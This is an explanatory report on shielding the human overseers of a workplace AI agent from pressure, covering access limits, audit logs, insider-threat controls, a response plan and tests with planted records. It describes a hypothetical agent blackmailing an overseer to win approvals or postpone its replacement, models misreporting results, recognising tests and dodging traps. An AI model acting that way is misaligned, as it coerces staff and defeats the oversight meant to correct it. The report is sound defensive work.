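Public writing can also help an agent impersonate someone. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. For users it already knew well and had recognised from real comments, it named the intended user for at least one of the two imitations 45% of the time. A colleague might be harder to fool than the model, but few colleagues would think they needed to check.

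The company should offer help with all of this but not require anyone to do it. Someone with 20 years of public work can't withdraw it, and they may not want to show their employer the accounts they would like to delete. Paying for a removal service and allowing a few hours of working time would be reasonable.

### Logs that the agent cannot read

Hiding approvers' identities from the agent seems to conflict with accountability. If a £9,000 payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company has to know who approved it, and its auditors can't learn much from "approval 4471". *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* likewise notes that companies and regulators need to see which agent acted and on whose behalf to assign responsibility.

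But the agent doesn't have to read the same record as the auditors. In the example company, an approval could work like this:

1. The agent sends a request to the approval system, which chooses an approver.
2. The approver decides, and the approval system verifies their security key.
3. The approval system writes the approver's name, the time, the decision and the reason to the audit log.
4. The agent gets back the reference number, the answer and a reason from the fixed list.

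The agent's tools also record its actions in the log, but the agent's account can't open, change or delete any entry. The log analyst can read the log, and someone else checks the entries about the analyst's own actions. This preserves the full record, and the agent loses access only to information it didn't need for requesting a payment.

The log can still reach the agent indirectly. Many logging systems email alerts and weekly summaries, which could easily go to the operations inbox. Somebody may also paste a few lines of the log into the work channel and ask the agent what went wrong. The company should send alerts to the oversight mailbox and give people a way to copy an entry without the approver's name.

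The log also records the overseers' own work in detail, including how fast they decide and how late they stay. The company needs to decide how long to keep the log and who may use it. An approver who expects their manager to rank them by speed has a good reason to approve requests without reading them properly.

### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to most of this information, because it is personal data even when it concerns someone's job. The UK's version has largely the same rules on these points. The EU's AI Act adds duties on logging and human oversight, but those do not apply yet.

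| Duty | Source | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the personal data that the purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary | GDPR, Article 5 | 25 May 2018 |
| Build data protection into the system and its default settings | GDPR, Article 25 | 25 May 2018 |
| Follow any national rules on employees' data | National law, as GDPR Article 88 allows | Depends on the country |
| Design high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and let people oversee them effectively | AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
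| Assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and keep its logs for at least six months | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a company's default settings must limit how much personal data it processes, how long it stores the data and who can access it. An agent that remembers everything its overseers say until somebody objects would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Employees can also ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them. If an overseer does, the company will have to search the agent's memory, which may contain details the company didn't know it had stored.

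Consent is usually a poor legal basis for using employees' data, since they may not feel free to refuse their employer. The company will normally need a different one. The GDPR also has stricter rules for health data, which are a concern for inferences as well as sick notes, because the agent may infer health information that nobody entered.

The legal idea of purpose doesn't catch every misuse. An approver might give a reason for refusing a payment, and the agent might later use that reason to word a more persuasive request. The company could describe both uses as "managing payments". *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which examines the privacy risks of AI memory, notes that purpose doesn't fully match the broader theory of contextual integrity. It argues that a privacy assessment must continue after collection and cover what a system later inferred or used in another context.

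The AI Act may not cover the operations agent's logs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that an agent is not necessarily one. In June 2026, the EU gave final approval to delaying the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include some in employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU.

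The high-risk list includes systems that assign work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An operations agent that answers supplier mail and books meetings probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if a manager asked it to rank the team by how quickly they close tickets.

The Act's duties to keep logs and assign overseers don't require the company either to show the agent the logs and the overseers' names or to hide them from it. A company could therefore meet every logging duty in the Act while its agent reads the log. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act does not adequately address the privacy problems of agents that work across people's personal and professional lives.

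## Protecting overseers who could be pressured

The example company has closed every cell in its grid except the five public profiles, but it should still expect some of its overseers' personal data to reach the operations agent. An approver may mention a divorce in the work channel, or an administrator in a hurry may reconnect an old account. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in a report on protecting AI companies' research insights that these can leak through conversations and visible screens. Personal secrets can leak the same way. The company therefore has to limit what the agent could gain by pressuring any one overseer, and make it easy for that overseer to ask for help.

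Companies already take similar precautions with their employees. Insider-threat programmes assume that a trusted person may turn against the company, make a serious mistake or act under pressure from somebody else. If an agent threatens its overseer, the company needs to plan for both as insider threats, because the overseer might give in.

### Controls for human insiders

The latest edition of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT guide, the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), draws on more than 3,000 incidents. Much of its advice also appears in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Five of the NIST controls are especially useful for protecting overseers.

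Separation of duties divides a job among several people, so that nobody can commit fraud or sabotage alone. In one of the CERT cases, an executive director had access to the bank accounts and the accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself, changed the payees' names in the records and created false invoices to match, and nobody else had to verify the changes. NIST adds, in a rule reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, that the people who administer access should not also administer audits. So in the example company, the administrator must not be able to edit the log that the log analyst reads. Otherwise, an agent that could pressure the administrator could get new permissions and have the log edited to hide them.

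Two-person approval requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. Gardner and colleagues note that employees are less likely to do something malicious if they need an accomplice. But some people find accomplices. A clerk at a US motor vehicle department and three others issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years. Two threatened approvers wouldn't need to conspire, because the agent could pressure each separately without either knowing about the other.

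NIST suggests rotating the people who give these approvals to make collusion harder. Rotation also makes a threat less useful, because the threatened approver may not be on duty when the agent needs them. However, the company has to protect the information of everyone on the rota, so a small group is better than the whole office.

Access review means checking regularly whether people still need their permissions. Gardner and colleagues recommend doing this whenever someone changes jobs, and at least once a year. The company should review the overseers' permissions as well as the agent's. If a team lead moved to sales two years ago but can still approve payments, the agent has an extra person to pressure, with no benefit to the company.

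Access rights should also end promptly when someone leaves. One organisation dismissed its director of information technology but left his administrative account open. About a month later, he used it to delete roughly 1,000 files from the organisation's web server.

NIST's rule on promptly removing access also covers people who have done nothing wrong. NIST tells organisations to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals, including those "through whom adversaries will cause harm". A blackmailed approver fits this description, so the company can remove their approval rights without accusing them of anything.

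Gardner and colleagues advise enforcing separation of duties with technical controls, since employees can easily get around a written policy. They acknowledge that small organisations may not have enough staff to divide every duty. A firm of ten people could ask its outside accountant to give the second approval for large payments.

### When the insider is software

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that insider-threat programmes written for people leave a gap now that AI models work on classified US networks. Their memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, recommends adapting these programmes to models. They call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

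That seems right about the harm, because an account with access to the HR mailbox can expose the same records whoever uses it. It is less true of prevention, because controls that restrict what an insider can do carry over well to agents, while those that depend on an insider's fears or personal history carry over less well.

| Control | Does it carry over to an agent? | What the company has to change |
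|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Yes | Close every route, because an agent can try all of them quickly |
| Separation of duties | Yes | Divide duties between agents and people, or between different models |
| Two-person approval | Yes | Make sure both approvers are people |
| Rotation | Only for the overseers | Rotate approvers; a new session of the same model is not a new colleague |
| Access review | Yes | Review more often than once a year |
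| Prompt removal of rights | Yes | Also end running sessions and cancel scheduled tasks |
| Background checks | Not directly | Test the model, and test again when the supplier changes it |
| Deterrence | Not directly | Don't rely on it |

An access limit with a small gap protects less against an agent than against a person. In another CERT case, a financial institution had disabled flash drives on nearly all its computers, but a senior analyst found the one it had missed. Over two years, he copied and sold more than two million customer records. An agent looking for an open folder could check thousands in an afternoon.

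Dividing duties between two agents may also achieve little if both run on the same model, because they may respond to a situation in the same way. Human colleagues differ more in temperament and loyalties. If one agent drafts a payment and the other checks it, the result may be like having an employee check their own work.

Deterrence works on people who fear being caught and punished. The company can't fine an agent or damage its career. It can restrict or replace the agent, but the blackmail test showed that warning the agent about this could make matters worse. Some models may behave better when they suspect they are being watched, which is a little like deterrence, but the company would then depend on the agent having that suspicion.

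In a rough parallel among humans, termination was the most common source of stress in Gardner and colleagues' incident collection, with 375 incidents, followed by resignation with 245. The collection includes only cases that ended in criminal charges and conviction or a finding of liability, so it can't be used to estimate how often dismissed employees retaliate. But the figures help explain why organisations, according to NIST, sometimes disable a person's accounts before telling them they are losing their job. The example company can likewise revoke its agent's permissions before a replacement notice could reach the operations inbox.

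A background check works only if the person who passed it is the one who comes to work. An AI agent's supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, and the old model's good record is then weak evidence about the new one. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing models in the conditions they will work in, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm if a model evades both. Testing is the weakest of the three because newer models often detect it.

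They also suggest defining in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model from access. A company can easily adopt this. The example company could decide now that any attempt to open an overseer's mailbox leads to immediate suspension. That decision is harder to make fairly in a busy week, when everyone wants the agent back.

### How much a second approver helps

The value of two-person approval depends on whether the approvers could come under pressure for separate reasons. Suppose a company has five people who can approve an agent's payments, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. Compromised here means that a threat would make them approve a request they should refuse, or keep quiet when they should stop the agent. The 5% is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real figure.

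If the five risks are independent, the chance that nobody is compromised is 0.95⁵, or 77.38%. The other probabilities follow:

- The chance that at least one person is compromised is 100% − 77.38% = 22.62%.
- The chance that exactly one is compromised is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 20.36%.
- The chance that at least two are compromised is 22.62% − 20.36% = 2.26%.

So if the agent needs only one approval and can choose whom to ask, there is a 22.6% chance that a compromised approver is available. If it needs two approvals, the chance that two compromised approvers are available is 2.3%. If the approval system instead picks the two people at random for each request, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

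Now suppose that the whole risk comes from one mailbox, like the administrator's in the company's original set-up, and that it contains something damaging about all five people. There is a 5% chance that its contents leak to the agent, which would compromise everyone. Each person's risk is still 5%, but requiring a second approval no longer adds any protection.

| Situation | At least one of five compromised | At least two of five compromised | Both of two random approvers compromised |
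|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has a separate 5% risk | 22.6% | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| One mailbox has a 5% chance of leaking and compromises everyone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The mailbox has leaked, and each person has a 50% chance of giving in | 96.9% | 81.3% | 25% |

With the shared mailbox, the company is less likely to have any compromised approvers. But if one is compromised, five are, and two randomly chosen approvers are 20 times as likely to both be compromised as they were with separate risks. The last row is more realistic because many people would refuse to give in. Even then, the agent would probably find two who gave in.

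The company should therefore choose a second approver whose secrets are unlikely to be in the same place as the first one's. The example company's approvers are both team leads in operations with the same manager, and their colleagues write about both of them. Someone in finance whose mail the agent has never handled would be a better second approver for large payments than another team lead.

Two-person approval should be required to let the agent do something, but not to stop it. If the company needed both team leads to agree before it could suspend the agent, the agent would have to pressure only one of them to stay running. If any of five people could suspend it alone, it would have to pressure all five. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all five are compromised is about one in 3.2 million. NIST similarly tells organisations to consider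 the risks of dual authorisation when safety requires an immediate response. If anyone can stop the agent, somebody will occasionally do so by mistake, and a few suppliers will get their answers a day late.

### Secrets, security clearances and the OPM breach

Governments have long worried about secrets that could be used against people in trusted positions. In the US, a directive from the Security Executive Agent, the official responsible for clearance policy, sets common criteria for access to classified information. Its guidelines list concealed conduct as a concern if it creates "a vulnerability to exploitation, manipulation, or duress". One example is an activity that could damage the person's standing if known. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also lists the potential for pressure and coercion as a factor in clearance decisions.

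The guidelines have human blackmailers in mind, such as foreign intelligence services, but the reasoning applies equally to an agent.

The guidelines also count it in someone's favour if they promptly corrected an omission before anyone confronted them, or if they took steps to make themselves less vulnerable. Officials may not draw a negative conclusion solely because someone has had mental health counselling. This rule is sensible as well as kind, because people who expected to lose their clearance for seeing a counsellor would have to hide it, which would create a new secret.

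A company can easily copy this attitude to disclosure, but it should be much more careful about copying the investigations. In looking for people with exploitable secrets, the US government built up an enormous collection of those secrets.

In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled background investigations for the US government, discovered that intruders had stolen many of its files. According to ISOO's *Update on Recent Cyber Incidents at OPM* (2015), the theft exposed the Social Security numbers and other sensitive information of 21.5 million people. The records included health, criminal and financial histories, details of relatives and acquaintances, and, in some cases, findings from investigators' interviews. About 19.7 million of those affected had applied for an investigation. The other 1.8 million had not applied and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners.

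The databases had the same weakness as the shared mailbox, since one theft exposed everybody in them. They also contained fingerprints, which people can never change. OPM (2015) later raised its estimate of the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

Much less is known about whether anybody used the files for coercion. In July 2015, OPM said it had no information suggesting any misuse. In September, it was still monitoring for misuse, and a group that included the FBI was studying how adversaries could exploit the fingerprints. Neither statement describes a case of coercion, but both were made within a few months of the discovery, so they don't rule out later coercion. Victims who gave in would also have had good reason to stay silent.

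The government offered the victims credit monitoring, identity-theft insurance and similar services for at least three years. These services could help a victim if a thief took out a loan in their name, but they wouldn't detect blackmail. Therefore, although the breach is strong evidence that a collection of secrets can leak, it provides almost no evidence about how often leaked secrets lead to threats.

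### How far to vet overseers

RAND considered pressure on staff in its work on securing model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that one of RAND's categories of attack, "human intelligence", covers extortion, bribes and insider threats. RAND's concern is extortion used to steal the weights. An AI agent might instead use threats to get a payment approved or its replacement postponed, but in both cases an employee with access has to decide how to respond.

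RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers. Measures against insiders become important at the third level:

| RAND's level | Measures that concern staff |
|---|---|
| 3 | Fewer people with access, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | A more advanced insider-threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
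| 5 | Active protection of executives and people who handle sensitive material |

The fourth level is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers, and the fifth is meant to stop the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. A company of 400 people that uses an agent for supplier mail doesn't need integrity tests or bodyguards. It can adopt the third level's shared approvals and limits on access, which don't require it to learn anything about its employees' private lives.

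RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go. The most controversial measures at the fourth and fifth levels were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts thought that weights couldn't be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. The experts agreed more on the basics, and RAND warns that investing heavily against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another. Even a company with excellent technical separation needs a plan for what to do if an approver is threatened.

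A reasonable argument for asking overseers about their vulnerabilities is that an employer that never asks may give approval rights to somebody deep in debt. The US guidelines treat people in that position as more likely to do something illegal for money. An agent could bribe such a person as easily as threaten them.

But the answers would create the kind of file that the company has been trying to keep away from the agent. They also wouldn't reliably show who would give in. Most people with debts or an illness can refuse a threat, and excluding them from oversight would be unfair and in some cases probably illegal. Monitoring employees more closely has a similar drawback. NIST warns that watching accounts for unusual behaviour may reveal things about people that the organisation did not know.

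Intrusive controls can also damage a company's relationship with its staff. Gardner and colleagues cite a survey in which many people who manage insider risk worried that restrictive controls could infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good people away. The guide recommends combining restrictions with fair treatment and practical support, because people tend to treat an employer as they feel it treats them. An overseer who trusts the company is also more likely to report a threat.

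Most companies would do better to let anyone decline or leave an oversight role without giving a reason. Employees already know their own secrets, so nobody has to write them down. Some will overestimate how well they would resist pressure, and the company won't find out until something goes wrong. The company can reduce that risk by offering a confidential conversation with an outside lawyer who keeps no record of the details. Organisations that protect classified information or the most capable models may have good reason to ask more, but they should guard the answers as carefully as the systems they are protecting.

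### What to do when an overseer is threatened

Suppose the head of operations receives the message about the hotel claim on Wednesday. The company should already have a written plan, and everyone in an oversight role should know the first step:

1. The overseer phones one of two named contacts or speaks to them in person. The overseer has to say only that someone is threatening them, and can keep the secret itself private.
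2. The contact suspends the agent by revoking its access, ending its sessions and cancelling its scheduled tasks and unsent messages. Nobody deletes its account or memory.
3. An administrator transfers the overseer's approval rights to a deputy within the hour, along with any power to change the agent's settings.
4. The log analyst copies the threat, the logs and the agent's memory to storage that the agent can't reach.
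5. Someone who doesn't oversee the agent reviews the overseer's recent approvals and checks whether the same leak exposed anyone else.
6. The company restores the overseer's rights after the review. Somebody the agent did not threaten decides whether to restart it.

If the threatened person has a role in the later steps, a deputy takes over that role. The agent is suspended early because it could otherwise carry out its threat or threaten another overseer. The plan works the same way if the agent is bluffing or an outsider is posing as the agent, since nobody has to establish the truth before acting.

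The agent is threatening to send the hotel claim to the finance director, who is therefore a poor choice of contact. One of the two contacts should be someone outside the company, such as its lawyer. Both need the power to suspend the agent without asking any of the five overseers.

The company should promise not to penalise anyone for receiving or reporting a threat, but it can't promise to overlook whatever the secret turns out to be. If the head of operations claimed a private trip as a business expense, they will have to repay the money. But someone who isn't handling the threat can deal with the expense claim, and coming forward can count in the overseer's favour, as it does in the clearance guidelines.

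That promise can make giving in the worse choice. Suppose fair treatment reduces the head of operations' cost of exposure from the earlier £30,000 to £2,000, which accounts for the repayment and an awkward conversation. Giving in would still cost £3,000, more than exposure, even if the agent were certain to carry out its threat.

Approval rights should transfer automatically and in the same way for everyone, so that the transfer doesn't look like a punishment. The overseer keeps their job, pay and ordinary access. NIST calls for system administrators, lawyers and HR managers to coordinate when an organisation disables a high-risk person's accounts, but most of them don't need to know what the overseer's secret is. As few people as possible should have access to the evidence file, because it contains the threat and perhaps proof of the secret.

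When reviewing past approvals, the company can follow Gardner and colleagues' recommendation for departing employees and check at least 30 days of activity, or 90 if the records exist. They also advise investigators to look for evidence that the person did nothing wrong. A threatened approver may have had a good reason to approve an unusual payment.

If the leak came from a source that covers all five overseers, replacing one of them with another won't help much. The deputies should then come from outside the group, and the contacts should speak privately to each of the other four, since one of them may have received a similar message and said nothing.

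These arrangements take up staff time. If approvers handle 20 requests a week and each takes three minutes, requiring a second approval for every request would add an hour a week. Requiring one for only the four largest payments would add 12 minutes. Deputies also need enough training to take over at short notice, and a false alarm could leave staff answering supplier mail themselves for a day. An employee who dislikes the agent might invent a threat to get it suspended, though checking the logs would usually help to establish whether the agent had sent one.

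The company should also tell the overseer what it can't prevent. The agent may have sent the claim before being suspended, or saved a copy somewhere nobody has checked. The overseer may want legal advice, some time off, or a chance to tell the finance director or their family before someone else does.

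## Testing whether the separation holds

So far, the example company has relied on its software to enforce the settings it chose. Microsoft's customers did the same with Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant that answers questions about a user's mail and files. Companies can label an email confidential and set a rule that stops the assistant from processing it. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error had let it pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft confirmed the problem in an advisory on 3 February and was still rolling out the fix a week later.

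The companies had set the rule to keep the emails from the assistant, but the assistant read them. Microsoft said the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", DIGIT reported. That may well be true, because the users had written the emails themselves.

A company that tested only its inboxes would have found nothing wrong, so the example company needs to test the separation broadly. It can first check the agent's permissions, then try every route to the data, question the agent, and finally set traps.

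### Permissions granted and permissions used

The company first compares the permissions the agent has with the ones it used in the past three months, as it would to measure permission creep. This finds leftover permissions, such as access to a shared folder that finance opened to the agent for an audit in April and forgot about.

The comparison needs a log of every tool call. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's answers looks like an audit trail but is useless for an investigation. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* also mentions an earlier Copilot glitch that allowed false audit logs. To check for false logs, the tester can open a harmless file through the agent's tools and see whether the log shows it.

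This check misses permissions that the agent uses but doesn't need. It also assumes the agent's access matches the list of permissions, so it would have missed the problem in the Copilot case, where the settings were correct.

### Trying every route

Next, a tester tries to reach overseer data with the agent's own account. For each of the grid's 30 cells, the tester tries to open the item directly, then searches for it, then looks in places people forget, such as sent mail, drafts, attachments, archives and backups. The administrator's old tokens should also fail.

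The tester has to sign in with the agent's account and also use the agent's tools. The fault in Copilot appeared only when someone asked the assistant. Signing in to the mailbox would have shown nothing unusual, because users were allowed to open their own Sent Items.

A person or a script should make the attempts, because an agent may misreport its own results. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes a simulated company in which a gateway blocks and records every change an agent attempts. Among other failures, the benchmark checks whether an agent tells a customer that a change went through when the system had refused it.

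If a search for the log analyst's sick note returns nothing, the AI system may not have access to the note, or the tester may have misspelled the name. The tester can find out which by repeating the same search from an account that should find the note.

A successful search would show the tester a colleague's private information, so each overseer can run the searches about themselves, or the tester can search for invented material. After the fix, Office365ITPros tested Copilot with a confidential email about a fictional "Project Bunny". Copilot's reply left out the email's contents but mentioned an internal reference. The tester should note replies like this, since "I can't show you the grievance about the first approver" reveals that the grievance exists and whom it concerns.

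Testing the known routes to overseers' personal information won't reveal what the agent can infer from permitted data or what people send it. These tests can also miss routes that nobody thought to list.

### Asking the agent what it knows

Questioning the agent can reveal facts that reached it by a route missing from the inventory. The tester opens a new session with the agent's usual instructions and memory, turns off its tools so that it can't look anything up, and asks what it knows about one overseer. The question should be open, because a specific one such as "Is the log analyst having dialysis?" would hint at the analyst's health. These sessions should not be saved to the agent's memory.

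Zhang and colleagues compared questioning agents with inspecting what they had read. After each task, they turned off the agent's tools and asked it about a particular sensitive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read material it didn't need in 48.2% of cases, but in only 40.1% had it both read such material and disclosed the fact when questioned. Questioning therefore missed about one in six cases of unneeded reading for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about one in five for GPT-5.1. An office tester would probably miss more, because Zhang and colleagues knew which fact to ask about.

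Questioning can also suggest that an agent read something it shouldn't have when it didn't. In 11.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the sensitive fact even though the inspection had found no unnecessary reading. It may have guessed the fact or worked it out from records it was allowed to see. The example company can test how readily its agent makes things up by also asking it about an invented colleague. If the agent says something true and private about a real overseer, the log analyst should search the logs for the source.

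### Planted records

A planted record is a fake item that raises an alarm when somebody opens or uses it. Security specialists have long used such records against human insiders. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider threats, cites a 2003 proposal to catch spies by placing false emails in mailboxes.

Fake records planted to detect misuse can work well on people. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn more by improperly sending loan customers to a private lender. When fake requests made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all the improper referrals. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016) found that people had difficulty telling generated fakes from real records, and that warning them about the fakes didn't change how they behaved.

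To match that 20%, a company of 400 would have to add 100 invented employees to its HR system. This would be a nuisance and might not help much, because an agent looking for information about one overseer has no reason to open other people's files.

Where fake files and keys are placed probably matters more than how many there are. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had small AI models attack a mock records service. In an early run, a model ignored the fake files beside its route, used a real key that the service had leaked, and exported the records. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one, and a model used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

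Models exported the records in 20 of 20 sessions with the leak open, and in none of 20 once Ghifiardi had closed it. The fake key didn't prevent any additional thefts, so a company should close the routes first and use planted records to find out when one has reopened.

The example company plants four:

| Place | Planted record | What sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight mailbox | A message titled "Replacement shortlist" | Anyone opening it |
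| HR system | An empty case file with the log analyst's name on it | Anyone opening it |
| The folder that held the administrator's notes file | A file with the old name and a fake password | Anyone opening the file or trying the password |
| Operations inbox | A message containing another fake password | Anyone trying the password |

The agent reads the operations inbox as part of its job, so only using the password found there would indicate a problem. It shouldn't be able to reach the other three places. The log analyst agrees to the HR file in advance. The file is empty because a colleague who found an invented scandal in it might believe it.

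Larger models also touch planted records, at least when told to attack. Tracebit, which sells such records and so has an interest in the result, ran 951 attacks by AI agents on a cloud account. Of the agents that gained administrator rights, 95.9% had touched a planted record before their first critical action. But telling agents that there might be deception cut full compromises from 20% to 3%, so the agents, unlike the people in the 2016 study, responded to the warning.

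An agent that suspects a trap may avoid it. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a fake report labelled the real targets as traps. Four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and other added traps, but in only 2 of 40 with them. The company also says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. Old fakes are easier to spot, for example because nobody has opened them for six months, so somebody has to keep them up to date. If no alarm goes off, the agent may never have reached the fake record, or it may have recognised the record and left it alone.

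False alarms also happen. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, an agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions but chose the fake one because it looked useful. Tracebit's customers have this problem with their own coding agents, and its product can teach approved agents to avoid the traps. Teaching them makes sense when the goal is to catch outsiders, but the example company wants to know what its approved agent does.

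### How much a clean result shows

If a failure happens with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials, where researchers may see no side effects because they treated few patients. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% after 20 tests with no failures, or about 1% after 300. Ghifiardi's upper limit for 0 out of 20 is 16.1% because it comes from a two-sided interval.

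Suppose the company asks its agent about the overseers in 300 sessions and the agent reveals nothing private. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, taking the 95% upper limit. At 100 sessions a week, that would mean about one failure a week. Only 60 of the 300 sessions are about any given overseer, so the upper limit for each overseer is about 5%.

These limits apply only to failures the test can detect. When a study finds zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many people the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. If questioning reveals only half of what the agent knows, 300 clean sessions rule out a rate above 2% rather than 1%.

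The formula is much less useful for routes. A mail server normally gives the same answer every time, so the company learns little more from 300 attempts on one folder than from one. Copilot could have passed 300 tests on the inbox and failed the first on Sent Items. The company should instead try more folders, file types and tools.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better in tests than in real use if it can tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

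Models may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. If the agent doesn't mention a test, that is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

It is less clear how much this changes what models do. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models act on what they recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention a test. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

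Tests of access avoid most of this uncertainty. A mail server refuses the agent's account whether or not the model suspects a test, and the tester doesn't need the model's cooperation. A bad result from questioning or a planted record is worth investigating, but a good one isn't a reason to leave open a route to overseers' personal information.

### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Check most likely to find it |
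|---|---|---|
| A new connector reopens a route | The agent has a tool that isn't in the inventory | Trying every route |
| Nobody removes a temporary permission | The permission has no expiry date and no recent use | Comparing permissions |
| An overseer forwards private mail to the agent | The operations inbox contains long quoted threads from an overseer's own address | Searching the inbox for overseers' names |
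| A backup or search index ignores access rules | A copy or preview appears although the original won't open | Trying every route |
| An update stops enforcing a rule | One folder or file type behaves differently from the rest | Trying every route again after updates |

Leaks through forwarded mail are the easiest to overlook because forwarding changes no permissions. An approver who wants the agent to pay an invoice may forward the whole conversation, including a paragraph about a custody hearing. A button that sends only the attached invoice would prevent most of these mistakes and would be quicker than forwarding.

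### A schedule and reasons to stop

The example company decides in advance when to run each check and which results will stop the agent:

| When | Check | Stop the agent if |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Alarms on planted records | Any alarm traces to the agent |
| Every week | Permissions granted and used | It used a permission that reaches overseers' mail, HR records or credentials |
| Every month, and after any new connector, model or major update | Every route | Private overseer data has reached it through an open route |
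| Every quarter | 300 question sessions, 60 for each overseer | It states a private fact and the logs show no permitted source |
| Twice a year | A practice shutdown | Any of its sessions or credentials still work afterwards |

If a route is open but the logs show that the agent never used it, the company closes the route the same day and keeps the agent running. The practice shutdown follows Microsoft's advice to rehearse disabling an agent and changing its credentials. The administrator set up the access, so someone else runs the checks.

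Stopping at the first alarm will sometimes punish an innocent mistake. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical model of planted records and human insiders, finds that waiting for repeated visits can reduce expected losses, but that acting on the first visit can be better when exposure does much more harm than a false alarm. Acting on the first visit suits the example company, where a false alarm means answering supplier mail by hand for a day or so.

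The first response can be automatic. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an alarm led the system to block the offending client about 0.3 seconds after its login attempt began, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. The example company can likewise have the system suspend the agent's account and let a person decide what happens next.

### A reopened route

The company's first round of checks finds no problems. Three months later, the administrator connects a company-wide document search so that the agent can find delivery notes. The weekly comparison shows one new permission, but it raises no concern because the agent uses it every day.

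At the next monthly check, the log analyst searches for their own name through the agent's tools. The results include a two-line preview of an HR letter about reduced working hours, though the letter itself won't open. The search service built its index with an account that can read every file, and it shows previews without checking who is asking. HR keeps letters about all five overseers in the same storage, so the grid has gone from 5 open cells to 10.

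The planted HR file raised no alarm because the alarm goes off only when someone opens the file, and the index had stored a copy. *WiP* describes a similar weakness in planted files that send a signal when read, since they may send nothing if the reader is offline.

The company repairs the route in this order:

1. The administrator disconnects the search service, and the log analyst repeats the search to confirm that it fails.
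2. A deputy for the log analyst, whose own data is involved, checks the 640 searches the agent has made since the connection. Three returned previews of letters about overseers, two about the log analyst and one about an approver. This meets the criterion for stopping the agent, so the company suspends it.
3. The administrator ends the agent's sessions and restores its memory from a copy made before the first of the three searches. Someone in operations re-enters the supplier notes it lost.
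4. The deputy tells the log analyst and the approver exactly what the agent saw.
5. The administrator builds a new index with an account that can open only the delivery-notes folder.
6. The tester tries every route again, because the repair may have changed something else.

The company also puts a unique nonsense phrase in each planted record and uses software to search for those phrases in everything the agent's tools return. This search would have caught the preview, whichever copy it came from, if the preview had included the phrase.

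In the second round of route tests, only the five public profiles are open, and the owner restarts the agent after two days. From then on, before the agent can use a new connector, the administrator has to try every route through it using a test account with the agent's permissions.
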